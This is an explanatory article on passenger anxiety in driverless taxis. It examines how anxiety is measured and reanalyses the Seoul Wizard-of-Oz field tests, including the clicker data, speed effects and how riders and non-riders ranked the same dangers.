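# Passenger anxiety in driverless vehicles and how riding experience changes what feels dangerous

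## What passenger anxiety is and how it is measured

Passenger anxiety is the unease a passenger feels about possible harm during a ride. People feel it beside a learner driver and in the back of an ordinary taxi, and researchers usually measure it by asking passengers to rate their own anxiety on a scale from 1 to 7. It has become a subject of its own because companies now carry paying passengers in robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves. SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the usual scale of driving automation, puts robotaxis at level 4, which means that they do all of the driving and need no human to take over, but only in the places and conditions they were built for.

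### Where robotaxis carry passengers

In August 2026, *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) reported that self-driving cars for hire had arrived, but only in some cities. Alphabet's Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its total at 14 cities. Two weeks later Waymo opened in Las Vegas, where Zoox, a competitor, was already operating. Waymo's service area there runs from Boulder Junction up the Strip to Sahara Avenue (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Tesla is also expanding a service (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*).

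Level 4 services expand one area at a time. At the end of October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The best measure of volume comes from California's regulator, whose figure for September 2026 is 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This total counts rides rather than riders, and it mixes first-timers with people who commute this way.

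Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a footprint of 30 cities by October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese report on Baidu's third-quarter results. That footprint is not limited to cities with paid driverless rides. Apollo Go runs a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai and takes fully driverless orders in Shenzhen, but it was still testing in London and Hong Kong. In mid-September, Popa wrote, no operator in London had permission to sell driverless rides to the public. So in most of the world, people asked about robotaxis still have to imagine one.

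### What the passenger lacks

A driver who dislikes the gap to the car in front can brake, but a passenger can only watch. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Exploring user comfort in automated driving* that people without active control may struggle to anticipate what the vehicle will do next. Taxi passengers also lack control, but they can pick up cues from the driver, such as a turned head or a foot coming off the pedal. Without a driver to watch, passengers notice the car slowing but not the reason for it. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same team's later interviews with passengers over sixty, quotes a woman who sometimes wondered whether the car was stopping for the red light, and whether it was about to turn right or left.

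The lack of a driver can also make passengers anxious. A taxi passenger can tell the driver that the car is rather close to a bus and get an answer. *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that one participant in its Seoul field test worried that there would be "no one to ask" after an accident.

Both teams ran a Wizard of Oz test instead of using a driverless car, with a hidden person doing what participants believed the machine was doing. In Delft, in the Netherlands, the participant sat behind a cloth-covered wooden shield and saw the road on three screens, while a trained driver on the other side drove a 7-kilometre loop. This method puts people in ordinary traffic at ordinary speeds (one stretch of the Delft loop had a limit of 100 km/h), which simulators and slow prototype shuttles cannot do. But both teams told participants that a human was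 on board for emergencies, and one Delft passenger said that she would have been less comfortable without "the man in the car". The tests therefore reproduce the loss of control quite well but the empty front seat rather badly, and they probably record less anxiety than a first ride alone would produce.

### Anxiety, perceived risk, trust and comfort

Anxiety is a feeling, whereas perceived risk is a judgement about how likely harm is and how bad it would be. An air traveller can know that flying is safe and still feel anxious. Trust is the belief that the vehicle will do its job safely when the passenger cannot control it. Comfort is a broader concept than any of these. Peng and colleagues define it as a state of ease and pleasantness that shifts with the passenger's expectations, the traffic and what the vehicle communicates. It also has a physical side that need not involve fear. Several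 of their passengers disliked the heat in the van and the way it bounced over speed bumps, but still called the ride comfortable.

Trust and anxiety are worth distinguishing because a passenger can feel both. One man in Delft liked the large gap that the car kept from the vehicles ahead, and said that it "makes me trust it more than I would if it was a driver". He also said that he was "not completely at ease", because he was thinking about accidents, and about Tesla in particular. On a questionnaire, he would presumably score high on trust but some way from calm, so a researcher who gave him only the trust items would miss his unease.

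Not every passenger makes these distinctions. Another man in the same sample said that trusting the car and feeling safe were "the same thing" for him. Peng and colleagues complain that studies also use comfort, trust and perceived safety interchangeably, often without defining them, and they mention a literature review that treated a wide range of subjective experiences as mostly a matter of comfort. So when a paper's summary reports that comfort went up, anxiety did not necessarily go down. *Trustworthiness of unmanned automated subway services and its effects on passengers' anxiety*, a study of driverless subways in Korea, separates the concepts more carefully, treating trustworthiness as the cause and passengers' anxiety and fear as the effects.

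Willingness to use the service is separate from anxiety, since somebody who is late for a train may be anxious in a robotaxi and still book it again the next day. *Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2020), a statistical analysis of field-test data from the Seoul group, uses willingness as its outcome.

### Anticipated and experienced anxiety

Anticipated anxiety is the anxiety a person predicts they would feel in a situation they have only heard or read about. Experienced anxiety is the anxiety a person reports, or shows physically, during the situation itself. The two are easy to confuse in a table of results because both often appear as an average between 1 and 7.

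Passengers who rate an event that did not happen during their ride are reporting anticipated anxiety, not experienced anxiety. Suppose that after an hour's ride a passenger rates how anxious a frozen navigation screen would make her, though the screen never froze. She is predicting her reaction, as a person at home would, but she can base her prediction on the ride. Much of the evidence on how riding changes fear comes from ratings of this kind.

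### The measures and what each one misses

**Scenario ratings.** A scenario is a description of one traffic or vehicle situation, such as "the view is blocked by a large vehicle ahead". People read a list of scenarios and rate the anxiety they would expect in each from 1 to 7. The method is cheap and covers events that researchers could not stage on a public road, such as a pedestrian jumping out. But raters are reacting to a sentence, so they have to imagine the speed, the weather and the driver, and those who have never been in a robotaxi may have no experience to draw on. To address this problem, Yoo and colleagues told their online raters to picture the passenger seat of a car driven by a friend who had just got a licence. This made the question answerable, but what people fear with a nervous beginner may not be what they fear with a machine.

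In the Seoul study, passengers carried a smartphone with a clicker app and were told to click whenever they felt anxious. The app ran from when the car began to move until the passenger got out. The method gets about as close to experienced anxiety as self-report can, and because each press is timed, researchers can match it to the traffic outside and the car's speed. But a press doesn't show how strong the anxiety was, so slight doubt and real fright are recorded identically, and some people will click at everything. A lack of presses is even harder to interpret, because the passenger may have been calm, too absorbed to think of the phone, or half asleep. Some of the Seoul passengers did have to fight drowsiness. The instruction may also prompt passengers to look for anxiety in themselves. Finally, passengers on the same route meet different traffic, so a rare danger gets few presses however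 frightening it is.

**Interviews over ride video.** After the ride, the Seoul researchers played back the moments when each passenger had clicked. They asked why the passenger had clicked and how strong the feeling was, from 1 to 7, since the button records neither. Passengers still give the rating from memory, and by then they know that nothing bad happened. Because the interviews cover only moments with a click, they miss any anxiety a passenger felt without clicking. Other tests film passengers over a longer period. *A Wizard of Oz Study on Passengers' Experiences of a Robo-Taxi Service* (2020) filmed 33 rides taken by ten people who used a simulated robotaxi for a week.

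The Delft team interviewed people for half an hour after a 20-minute ride, without replaying any video. Three researchers coded a share of the transcripts and compared their codes until they agreed in 75 to 82 percent of cases, and one of them then coded the rest. This produced a detailed list of what passengers noticed, with the number of people who mentioned each thing. Those numbers do not measure how strongly passengers felt, so even if ten people mentioned speed, it may have been less frightening than something that terrified two.

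Skin conductance rises when the hands sweat, which they do within a few seconds of anything arousing, because damp skin conducts electricity better. Two electrodes on the fingers can record this throughout a ride, and the passenger does not have to notice, decide or remember anything. The signal shows arousal but not its cause. Fear raises it, but so do excitement, amusement and a hard brake that frightened nobody. One Delft passenger said that she would be "more alert, but not necessarily less comfortable", and a sensor could well have registered her alertness as if it were fear. Heat also causes sweating. The Delft van had no air conditioning and the rides took place in June and July, so sweat would have been poor evidence of anxiety there. Skin conductance is most useful alongside a video or a button, which can at least show what was happening when the signal rose.

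Researchers also give passengers trust questionnaires before and after the ride. In Seoul, they asked passengers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how safe they thought autonomous vehicles were compared with human drivers. The answers record settled opinions but miss changes during the ride, so a passenger who was frightened for one minute of a twenty-minute ride may give the same score before and after. The scores also don't show what passengers trust. Some in Delft said their trust depended on the safety driver or on the authorities having approved the experiment, so a high score from them would partly reflect trust in those safeguards rather than in the vehicle.

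### Before and after, or riders against non-riders

One way to test whether riding changes what frightens people is to question the same people before and after a ride. Each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones, so it doesn't matter that one person gives many 6s and another never goes above 4. But a change in scores need not come from the ride. People answer more calmly the second time because they have seen the questions. Those who were unusually nervous the first time will on average score lower the next time whatever happens, an effect called regression to the mean. And people who have just been hosted by a research team for an hour tend to give kinder answers. A control group that fills in the form twice without riding would account for the first two effects but not the third.

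The alternative is to survey riders and non-riders once each and compare their average ratings. The Seoul rankings come from this method, as do surveys that compare robotaxi customers with the general public. It requires no follow-up survey and can include hundreds of non-riders. But people who ride in driverless cars have usually chosen to, so they may have been less anxious to begin with. If non-riders rate a scenario at 5.5 and riders at 4.5, the averages alone cannot rule out that the riders would have rated it 4.5 before their first ride, in which case riding had no effect. Differences in age, sex or driving experience between the groups can also produce such a gap.

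Randomly choosing half of the volunteers to ride first, and having everyone rate the scenarios before the other half rides, would remove most of this problem. Such an experiment is expensive when each passenger needs a car, a hidden driver and an hour of road, and the field tests so far are small, with 28 participants in Seoul and 27 usable interviews in Delft. Averages from samples this small vary considerably by chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the average from 28 people has a standard error of 1.5/√28, or about 0.28, and a 95 percent margin of error of a little over half a point either way.

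## The Seoul field tests and what made passengers anxious

In Seoul, Yoo and colleagues, most of them engineers at Sookmyung Women's University, simulated a driverless taxi service by hiding a human driver in an ordinary car. They published the results in 2020. Hyundai Motor Company paid for part of the work and employed one of the researchers. According to Lee and colleagues, from the same group, the service was simulated because self-driving technology could not yet handle a crowded city centre and Korea had no laws allowing such vehicles on general roads. The method came from an earlier test in the city of Daejeon, which Kim, Chang and colleagues describe in *Autonomous Taxi Service Design and User Experience*.

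Seoul now has real self-driving taxis, but passengers still share them with a member of staff. The city raised its night fleet in Gangnam from seven cars to 19 in August 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Seoul doubles late-night autonomous taxi fleet in Gangnam*). In November, all of them still had a backup driver behind the wheel (CNN Indonesia, 2026, *19 Taksi Tanpa Sopir Beroperasi di Seoul, Dipesan Lewat Aplikasi*). The city planned to start its first service with an empty driver's seat at the end of that month, with a safety manager in the front passenger seat at first, according to a Korean newspaper report (정, 2026, *내달 상암서 서울 첫 레벨4 자율주행 택시…라이드플럭스가 맡는다*). The passengers in the simulation also believed that they had a technician on board, so their situation was closer to that of a Gangnam night passenger today than to that of someone alone in a Waymo.

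### From 84 scenarios to one route

The researchers brainstormed 84 scenarios that might make a passenger anxious. They wanted to design a passenger interface, so they dropped every scenario that only better sensors or driving software could resolve. They grouped similar scenarios into 33 factors and kept 22 that they thought they could create in a field test.

Next, 320 people rated the 22 scenarios online. Eleven averaged at least 5 out of 7, and the team looked for streets where a car would be likely to encounter them, first in street-level pictures on an online map and then in person. A frozen navigation system scored below 5, so the route was not designed to produce one.

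The finished route ran from the university to Gyeonggyojang, a historic house, and back, and took about an hour. (Lee and colleagues give about 7 km and 30 minutes for the Seoul and Daejeon rides, which may cover the outward leg only.) It had five sections:

- a two-lane road by a school, with jaywalkers, motorcycles and porters unloading trucks onto the road
- the front of a railway station, crowded with taxis, buses and trucks, where the team expected close vehicles, blocked views and difficult lane changes
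- a run of intersections with turns
- a quiet road past an apartment complex, where the team could safely stage an accident alarm
- an alley

The route did not produce all eleven scenarios it was designed to produce. The team's summary lists five scenarios that never occurred in the field tests, and four of them were among those eleven: a strange warning sound, an object in the road, a stop in the middle of a crosswalk and a left turn with the right indicator on. The route included an alley because online raters feared "traveling at high speed in a narrow alley", but the car crept through it. Passengers therefore experienced ordinary downtown traffic with one staged alarm, and much of what people had said they would fear most did not happen.

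### The car, the driver and the passengers

The car was the model that Korean taxi companies used most. An opaque partition separated the driver from the front passenger seat. It also blocked part of the driver's view, so the team mounted cameras on the side and rear and gave the driver a display. In a control centre, a researcher watched live video of the passenger and the street, gave the driver instructions through an earphone and operated the passenger's screen. Passengers called the car with a smartphone app and heard a greeting when they got in. The car set off once they had fastened their seat belts, and a navigation display showed the route.

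The driver's job was to imitate a self-driving car by driving smoothly, avoiding sudden starts and stops, keeping within the speed limit and letting other vehicles in. Passengers who disliked the timid driving were therefore reacting to a person's imitation of a robotaxi. When the team asked what was worse than in a conventional taxi, 10 of the 25 answers concerned inflexible driving. One participant said people take taxis to arrive sooner, and another was uneasy that the car drove below the speed limit.

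The choice of seat also mattered. In the first pilot rides, passengers sat in the back, where they soon became drowsy and had less chance to feel anxious. Passengers in the main test sat in front, beside the partition, with a full view of the traffic. A customer who sits in the back of a real robotaxi and looks at a phone may well feel less anxiety than the clicker recorded in the main test.

The participants signed up online and received 20,000 won an hour for a session of about three hours. Twenty-one of the 28 took part in the first field test (three in the pilot, 18 in the main test), and the other seven took part in a later test of new interface functions. Three quarters were women and half were in their twenties. Most drove less than once a week, and about a fifth had never driven at all. Before the ride they rated their usual anxiety at 3.04 out of 7 in cars that other people drive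 and at 3.64 in ordinary taxis.

### Did they believe it?

Lee and colleagues, who pooled the Seoul riders with 43 from Daejeon, write in one passage that all of them believed the car drove itself. In another, they report that 74 percent thought the car had driven itself throughout, while the rest thought the safety person had stepped in at times. The second figure is more useful because participants were asked directly how much of the drive the car had completed unaided. One convinced participant had noticed that no sound came from the pedals or the steering wheel. Another had at first suspected the driver, but changed their mind after seeing that the rear-view mirror was covered.

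The more of the drive passengers attributed to the machine, the less nervous, uncomfortable and afraid they said they were (correlations of −0.32, −0.38 and −0.37), although believing that a person was helping might be expected to calm them. Only the correlation with discomfort is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and only just (p = 0.046). The reported p-values fit a sample of 28, so the correlations probably come from the Seoul riders alone. It is also unclear which influenced the other. Doubts about the technology could make a passenger anxious, but an already anxious passenger could also interpret jolts as a human taking over. Either way, about a quarter of the participants were not rating a ride they believed to be fully automatic.

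### What made passengers press the button

The 21 riders in the first test pressed the clicker 137 times, or six or seven times each on average. Their ratings of those moments, given while watching the video, averaged about 3.7 out of 7. They had given ordinary taxis almost the same rating before the ride, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the taxi rating described a general impression rather than particular moments. Still, the result suggests that most of these moments were mild.

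Yoo and colleagues sorted the presses into 26 causes and ranked the causes by total score, which is mean anxiety multiplied by the number of presses. Vehicles cutting in, for example, scored 3.25 × 18 = 58.5. The table lists the five causes with the highest totals and three that ranked lower.

| Cause | Riders who clicked (of 21) | Clicks | Mean anxiety (1–7) | Total score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
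| Another vehicle cutting in | 11 | 18 | 3.25 | 58.5 | 1 |
| Turning | 8 | 10 | 4.25 | 42.5 | 2 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 12 | 3.78 | 41.5 | 3 |
| Illegally parked vehicles | 11 | 12 | 3.33 | 40.0 | 4 |
| Alleys and narrow roads | 8 | 8 | 4.79 | 33.5 | 5 |
| System errors (position or route) | 3 | 4 | 3.40 | 13.5 | 15 |
| Joining section | 1 | 2 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 17 |
| Interrupted view | 2 | 2 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 18 |

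Cut-ins and illegal parking were two of the four leading causes of anxiety on the road, but neither was among the 22 scenarios that the online raters saw, so the raters could not have predicted them on the questionnaire. The brainstorm may have included them before later cuts removed them, or the researchers may not have thought of them. Either way, a list of described dangers can miss the ones that passengers meet most often.

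Passengers' comments on the video show that a click could mean different things. One rider said about the cut-ins that this was the first time it had happened to them in a robotaxi, and another said they might have been just as anxious in a conventional taxi. A third was anxious because the car let every vehicle in and the journey was getting longer, which is closer to impatience than to fear of harm. Passengers also worried during turns when other vehicles turned alongside, and one expected the car to hit another taxi during a U-turn.

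Around pedestrians, parked vehicles and alleys, passengers repeatedly worried about whether the car had detected the hazard. One passenger, watching people jaywalk through stationary traffic, wondered whether the robotaxi could detect them. Another was uneasy when it crossed the centre line to get round a parked vehicle. In an alley, a pedestrian walked on unaware of the car, and the passenger had no horn and could only watch. A driver behind the partition had presumably seen all of this, but passengers had no sign of it inside the car, and this lack of information made them as anxious as the events on the street. When the team asked separately about the most anxious moment of the ride, 35 percent of the 23 answers named something outside the car, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian in an alley, which is broadly consistent with the clicks.

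### What the total score rewards

The total score for each cause is the sum of all the anxiety ratings passengers gave it over 21 rides, because it multiplies the mean rating by the number of ratings. It is a sensible measure for a designer deciding which problem to tackle first, but a poor guide to what frightens people most, because a mild event that happens often can outrank a terrifying one that happens rarely.

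Ranking causes by total anxiety can favor frequent causes over severe ones, as the cut-ins show. Among the fourteen causes that drew five clicks or more, alleys have the highest mean anxiety and cut-ins come thirteenth, ahead only of a lack of information. Suppose a truck had shed its load in front of one car and the passenger had rated the moment 7. Its total would have been 7, below that of an interrupted view, and it would have taken nine such moments to overtake the cut-ins (9 × 7 = 63). Ranking by the mean has the opposite weakness, since the highest mean in the whole list, 5.00 for joining sections, comes from two clicks by one person.

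Both measures also leave out how often each event happened. Eighteen clicks on cut-ins could come from 20 cut-ins or from 200, and Yoo and colleagues do not report how many there were, although their cameras filmed the street throughout. This matters most for the causes with few clicks. Only two riders clicked because something interrupted their view, on a route past a station full of buses and trucks. Blocked views may bother passengers much less than they expect, or the car may seldom have been behind anything large. Three people made only four clicks for system errors, with a mean of 3.40, but most passengers probably had no error to react to. Riders' later ratings of a frozen navigation system therefore reflect anticipated anxiety.

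In six of the 26 rows, the published total does not equal the published mean multiplied by the click count. Pedestrians, for example, should score 3.78 × 12 = 45.4, but the table has 41.5. In five of the six rows, the total matches if the mean is multiplied by one click fewer, perhaps because a passenger pressed the button and gave no rating afterwards. Correcting the totals would move pedestrians from third place to second but leave the same five causes at the top. With 21 riders, the exact order within the top five means little. Cut-ins lead by 16 points, but the next three totals lie within 2.5 points of one another, which is less than the rating of a typical click.

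### Speed

In many cases, passengers were more anxious at low speeds than at high ones, the opposite of what Yoo and colleagues had expected. They recorded the car's speed from its diagnostic port and compared the average speed in each section of the route with the number of clicks there and the number of people who clicked. Anxiety was highest in the alley, where the car was going very slowly. They concluded that in downtown traffic, the character of the street matters more than the speed.

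The conclusion is plausible, but the click counts are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because passengers have more time to press the button on slow sections. Half a kilometre takes three minutes at 10 km/h and 36 seconds at 50 km/h, so a passenger clicking at a steady rate would produce five times as many clicks at the slower speed. Clicks per minute would have been a fairer measure. The alley's mean rating of 4.79 is better evidence, because extra time does not inflate it in the same way.

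Speed and surroundings also go together in a city. Cars slow down around pedestrians, parked vans and oncoming traffic, and speed up where the road is clear, so comparing road sections cannot separate the effect of driving at 10 km/h from the effect of being in an alley. That would require driving the same car through the same alley at two speeds. Online raters feared fast driving in a narrow alley, but this remains untested on the road. The results cover only city speeds under a cautious driver, so they don't show how passengers would feel on a motorway.

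Five passengers clicked a total of six times because of "speed (fast or slow)", with a mean of 4.10, higher than the means for cut-ins or pedestrians. Two of them described unexpected changes of speed. One was anxious when the car accelerated on a wide road to keep up with traffic, and the other when it suddenly slowed down. Yoo and colleagues put such reactions down to riding in an autonomous vehicle for the first time and expected them to fade with more rides. Their test could not show whether they do, because each participant rode only once.

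## How riders and non-riders ranked the same dangers

Not every scenario could occur on the route, so Yoo and colleagues also gave their passengers the 22-scenario questionnaire that the online raters had answered. The online raters had never ridden in a robotaxi, so the differences between the two groups' average ratings are the Seoul study's evidence that riding changes what frightens people. The table lists eight of the 22 scenarios in the order the non-riders ranked them.

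| Scenario | Non-riders' mean | Riders' mean | Change | Non-riders' rank | Riders' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian suddenly jumps out at a crosswalk | 6.59 | 6.00 | −0.59 | 1 | 1 |
| A large object falls from a truck | 6.22 | 5.21 | −1.01 | 2 | 7 |
| The distance to the vehicle ahead is very small | 5.86 | 4.86 | −1.00 | 5 | 11 |
| The car turns left with the right indicator on | 5.76 | 5.36 | −0.40 | 6 | 6 |
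| A strange warning sound in the car | 5.72 | 5.71 | −0.01 | 7 | 2 |
| A large vehicle ahead blocks the view | 5.42 | 4.50 | −0.92 | 8 | 14 |
| The navigation system stops responding | 4.45 | 5.56 | +1.11 | 18 | 4 |
| The car drives without explaining its direction | 4.32 | 4.82 | +0.50 | 20 | 13 |

Both groups ranked the pedestrian scenario first. Riders rated a close vehicle ahead and a blocked view about a point lower than non-riders did, and both scenarios ranked six places lower among riders. Riders rated a frozen navigation system more than a point higher, which moved it from 18th place to fourth. Yoo and colleagues describe this as a 17-place rise in their text, but their table correctly shows 14. Sorting the non-riders' averages confirms that the frozen system ranked 18th, between unfamiliar roads (4.50) and a road under construction (4.34).

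Across all 22 scenarios, the mean score was 5.13 for non-riders and 4.85 for riders. Riders scored 17 scenarios lower than non-riders did and five higher. Yoo and colleagues interpret the generally lower scores as a sign that experience makes people feel safer, and they expect anxiety to fall quickly if many people ride early on.

Riders and non-riders ranked the 22 scenarios more similarly than the biggest changes suggest. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a scenario's two ranks and n is the number of scenarios. The squared differences add up to 444, so ρ = 1 − 2,664/10,626, or about 0.75. The frozen navigation system accounts for 196 of the 444, and without it the correlation over the other 21 scenarios is 0.87.

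The score for an object falling from a truck dropped by 1.01, the largest drop in the list, but Yoo and colleagues do not discuss it. They explain similar drops for a close vehicle and a blocked view by saying that such situations cause less anxiety once people have experienced them. But no truck shed its load in front of a passenger in the first field test, so riders, like non-riders, were rating the anxiety they anticipated. Getting used to falling objects therefore does not explain the lower score.

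### Ranks that moved while the fear stayed the same

A scenario's rank depends on the scores of the other 21 as well as its own. The strange warning sound ranked seventh among non-riders and second among riders, although its mean score barely differed (5.72 and 5.71). It ranked higher among riders because they gave lower scores to five scenarios that non-riders had put above it: the falling object, the fast turn, the fast drive through an alley, the close vehicle and the wrong indicator. The wrong indicator ranked sixth in both groups, although riders rated it 0.40 lower.

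Yoo and colleagues also treat a change in rank as a change in fear when they discuss a vehicle approaching head-on in a narrow alley, which rose from 12th to ninth. They suggest that passengers rated it higher because something similar had happened to them in the alley on the route. But its mean score rose by only 0.07, from 4.93 to 5.00. It passed four scenarios whose scores had fallen and was passed by one, the frozen navigation system.

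The frozen navigation system ranked higher among riders mainly because its own score rose. Its rider score of 5.56 would have placed it eighth in the non-riders' list, ten places above its actual rank there. It gained the other four places because riders gave lower scores to scenarios that had ranked above it. The close vehicle's drop also came from its own score, since the 4.86 riders gave it would have placed it 12th in the non-riders' list.

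Three of the five scores that rose did so by 0.12 or less: the road under construction, the oncoming vehicle in the alley and a stop in the middle of a crosswalk. The scores for the frozen navigation system and driving without explanation rose more. Yoo and colleagues connect these two because both deprive passengers of information about where the car is going.

Of the four malfunctions that Yoo and colleagues count among the riders' top eight dangers, only the frozen navigation system became clearly more frightening. The mean for the four rose from 5.26 to 5.44, entirely because of the frozen system. The mean for the other three (the warning sound, the wrong indicator and the stop in the crosswalk) slipped from 5.53 to 5.40. The mean for the remaining 18 scenarios fell further, from 5.10 to 4.72, so most of the malfunctions roughly held their level while fear of the road declined.

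### How much of the change could be chance

Yoo and colleagues report no significance test for the comparison and no standard deviations, so a reader can only estimate the margin of error. If individual ratings again have an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between the means of 28 riders and 320 non-riders is 1.5 × √(1/28 + 1/320), or about 0.30, and the 95 percent margin is a little under ±0.6. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of riders.

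Seven differences are larger than that margin. Scores rose for the frozen navigation system and fell for the falling object, the close vehicle, the blocked view, the fast turn, the U-turn and the pedestrian. The last two differences are only slightly larger than the margin. The score for driving without explanation rose by 0.50, which is smaller than the margin, so chance could have produced the rise. It is slightly stronger evidence than its size suggests because most other scores fell, but much weaker evidence than the rise for the frozen navigation system.

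With 22 comparisons, about one would pass a 95 percent test by chance. A common correction divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold here to about 0.90 points. The frozen navigation system, the falling object and the close vehicle still pass, and the blocked view passes narrowly at 0.92. If the true standard deviation were 1.8 instead of 1.5, only the frozen navigation system would pass. The main contrast in the Seoul results is therefore probably not due to sampling error, although the evidence is stronger for the rise than for the falls.

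The fall in 17 of the 22 mean ratings is weaker evidence of a general drop than it seems. If the scenarios were independent coin tosses, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 60 tries. But the same 28 people rated every scenario, and a few calm people in a group that small would lower most of the means together. If people's personal averages over the whole list have a standard deviation of about one point, the overall gap of 0.28 has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way. The general drop could therefore be chance, even though some of the individual changes are not.

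Ranks are even less certain, especially in the middle of a list. *csranks* (2024), a paper on software that calculates margins of error for rankings, gives an example from the PISA school mathematics tests. The United Kingdom ranks 13th by estimated score, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rank runs from seventh to 23rd. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) notes that small fluctuations in survey responses can also move a university up or down in league tables.

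The scores on the Seoul list are just as close together. The riders' eighth to 20th places span only 0.89 points, from 5.14 to 4.25. A blocked view ranks 14th and a road under construction 16th, but their means differ by only 0.04, the difference one rider would make by scoring one point higher. Conclusions based on moves of two or three places are therefore very weak, and even the six-place drops are best judged by the scores.

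### Which riders answered

Yoo and colleagues present the comparison as part of the first field test, in which 21 people rode, but the published means suggest a larger group. Ratings are whole numbers, so the mean of 21 ratings must be a whole number divided by 21, and only seven of the 22 rider means fit. The mean for a blocked view, 4.50, would need a total of 94.5 points. With 28 answers, 19 of the 22 means fit, and two of the three exceptions fit 27 answers, as they would if one person had skipped the question. One of these is the mean for the frozen navigation system, 5.56, which is 150/27 rounded to two decimals.

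The riders' column therefore seems to include the seven people from the second field test, who would make up a quarter of the riders. They rode the same route in a car with new functions designed to make them less anxious, including spoken reassurance about hazards and an animated display of the next turn.

Those seven riders could not have produced the rise for the frozen navigation system on their own. Even if all seven had given it the maximum score of 7, the other 20 would have had to average 5.05 to reach the published total, which is still 0.6 above the non-riders. The seven might, however, have produced the rise for driving without explanation. If the 21 riders in the first test had rated it 4.32, as the non-riders did, the seven would have needed an average of about 6.3 to lift the overall mean to 4.82. People who had just heard the car explain itself could plausibly dread a silent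 one. Yoo and colleagues do not give separate means for the two tests, so nobody can check this from the published figures.

The two groups also differed in sex and age. Of the online raters, 70.7 percent were men, almost half were in their forties, and only 12.9 percent were in their twenties or younger. Three quarters of the riders were women, and half were in their twenties. Women have usually been more worried than men about automated vehicles in earlier research. *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles* reviews that research and cites one study in which women rated traffic situations involving such vehicles as much riskier than men did, and another in which women felt more anxious, though the gap narrowed with age.

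On that evidence, the higher share of women among riders should have raised their scores, so it cannot explain why most of the scores were lower, and it may even have hidden part of the fall. It could, however, have contributed to the rises. The share of women was about 46 percentage points higher among riders, so for sex alone to account for the 1.11-point rise for the frozen navigation system, women would have to rate that scenario about 2.4 points higher than men (1.11/0.457). That is hard to believe on a seven-point scale. For driving without explanation, a gap of 1.1 points would be enough, which is more plausible.

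Age probably worked the other way. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who ran a British survey of 1,000 people and argued that self-driving vehicles would appeal more to men and to the young. A younger group might therefore rate every danger a little lower even before riding. Yoo and colleagues could have reweighted the online raters to match the riders' sex and age, but so few of the 320 raters were in their twenties that the results would have depended heavily on a small number of young women.

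The riders had also volunteered for an hour in a driverless taxi, but they were not obviously enthusiasts. Before the ride, they rated the safety of autonomous driving technology at 3.79 on average, slightly below the 4 that meant as safe as a human driver. Adding the 22 scenarios to that questionnaire would have taken a few minutes and removed most of the uncertainty about whether the groups already differed.

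### The newly licensed friend

The most serious flaw in the comparison is that the two groups rated different drivers. The online raters pictured a newly licensed friend, while the riders had just spent an hour in what most of them believed was a self-driving car. One item in the published list reflects both versions in its wording, "the robo-taxi (driver) drives without any explanation of the direction".

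Being nervous beside a new driver is reasonable. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the protocol for an American trial of training for teenagers, describes crash risk as peaking immediately after licensing. Inexperience matters when following another vehicle closely. In *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors*, novices followed the car ahead much as experienced drivers did. When a collision threatened without a system warning, novices reacted as fast as experienced drivers and braked harder, but still tended to come closer to hitting the car. Someone who imagines a beginner a few metres behind a bus has good reason to give a high score.

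Riders who rated "the distance to the vehicle ahead is very small" presumably had the hidden driver's cautious style in mind. Picturing a better driver could be enough to explain why they rated the situation a point lower than the online group did. The same could be true of a blocked view, where the worry is whether the driver will cope with what comes out from behind the truck, and of the falling object, which calls for quick and steady reactions. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have experienced the situation, so it fits the falling object better than the explanation from experience does.

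A frozen navigation screen, by contrast, is more worrying in a driverless car than in a friend's car. The friend can still see the road and read the signs, and the passenger can ask where they are going or check the route on a phone. The frozen screen is a nuisance there, and a score of 4.45, fifth from the bottom, seems about right. In a car with no visible driver, the screen is the passenger's main evidence that the car is tracking its location correctly. Likewise, passengers don't expect a friend to announce each turn, but a driverless car that gives no indication of its next move leaves them guessing.

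The change of driver alone could produce both shifts, without the ride having changed anyone's feelings. For example, a few hundred people who had never been near a robotaxi could rate the scenarios at home, half imagining a ride with a newly licensed friend and half imagining a ride in a robotaxi. If the first group rated a close vehicle 5.9 and a frozen screen 4.5, and the second group rated them 4.9 and 5.6, the results would almost exactly match the Seoul table.

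To separate the two explanations, a study would need non-riders to rate the scenarios for a robotaxi. Yoo and colleagues could have done this by sending half of the online raters a version of the questionnaire that specified a robotaxi. If those raters had scored a close vehicle near 5.9 and a frozen screen near 4.5, the ride would better explain the changes. If their ratings had looked like the riders', the imagined driver would be the better explanation.

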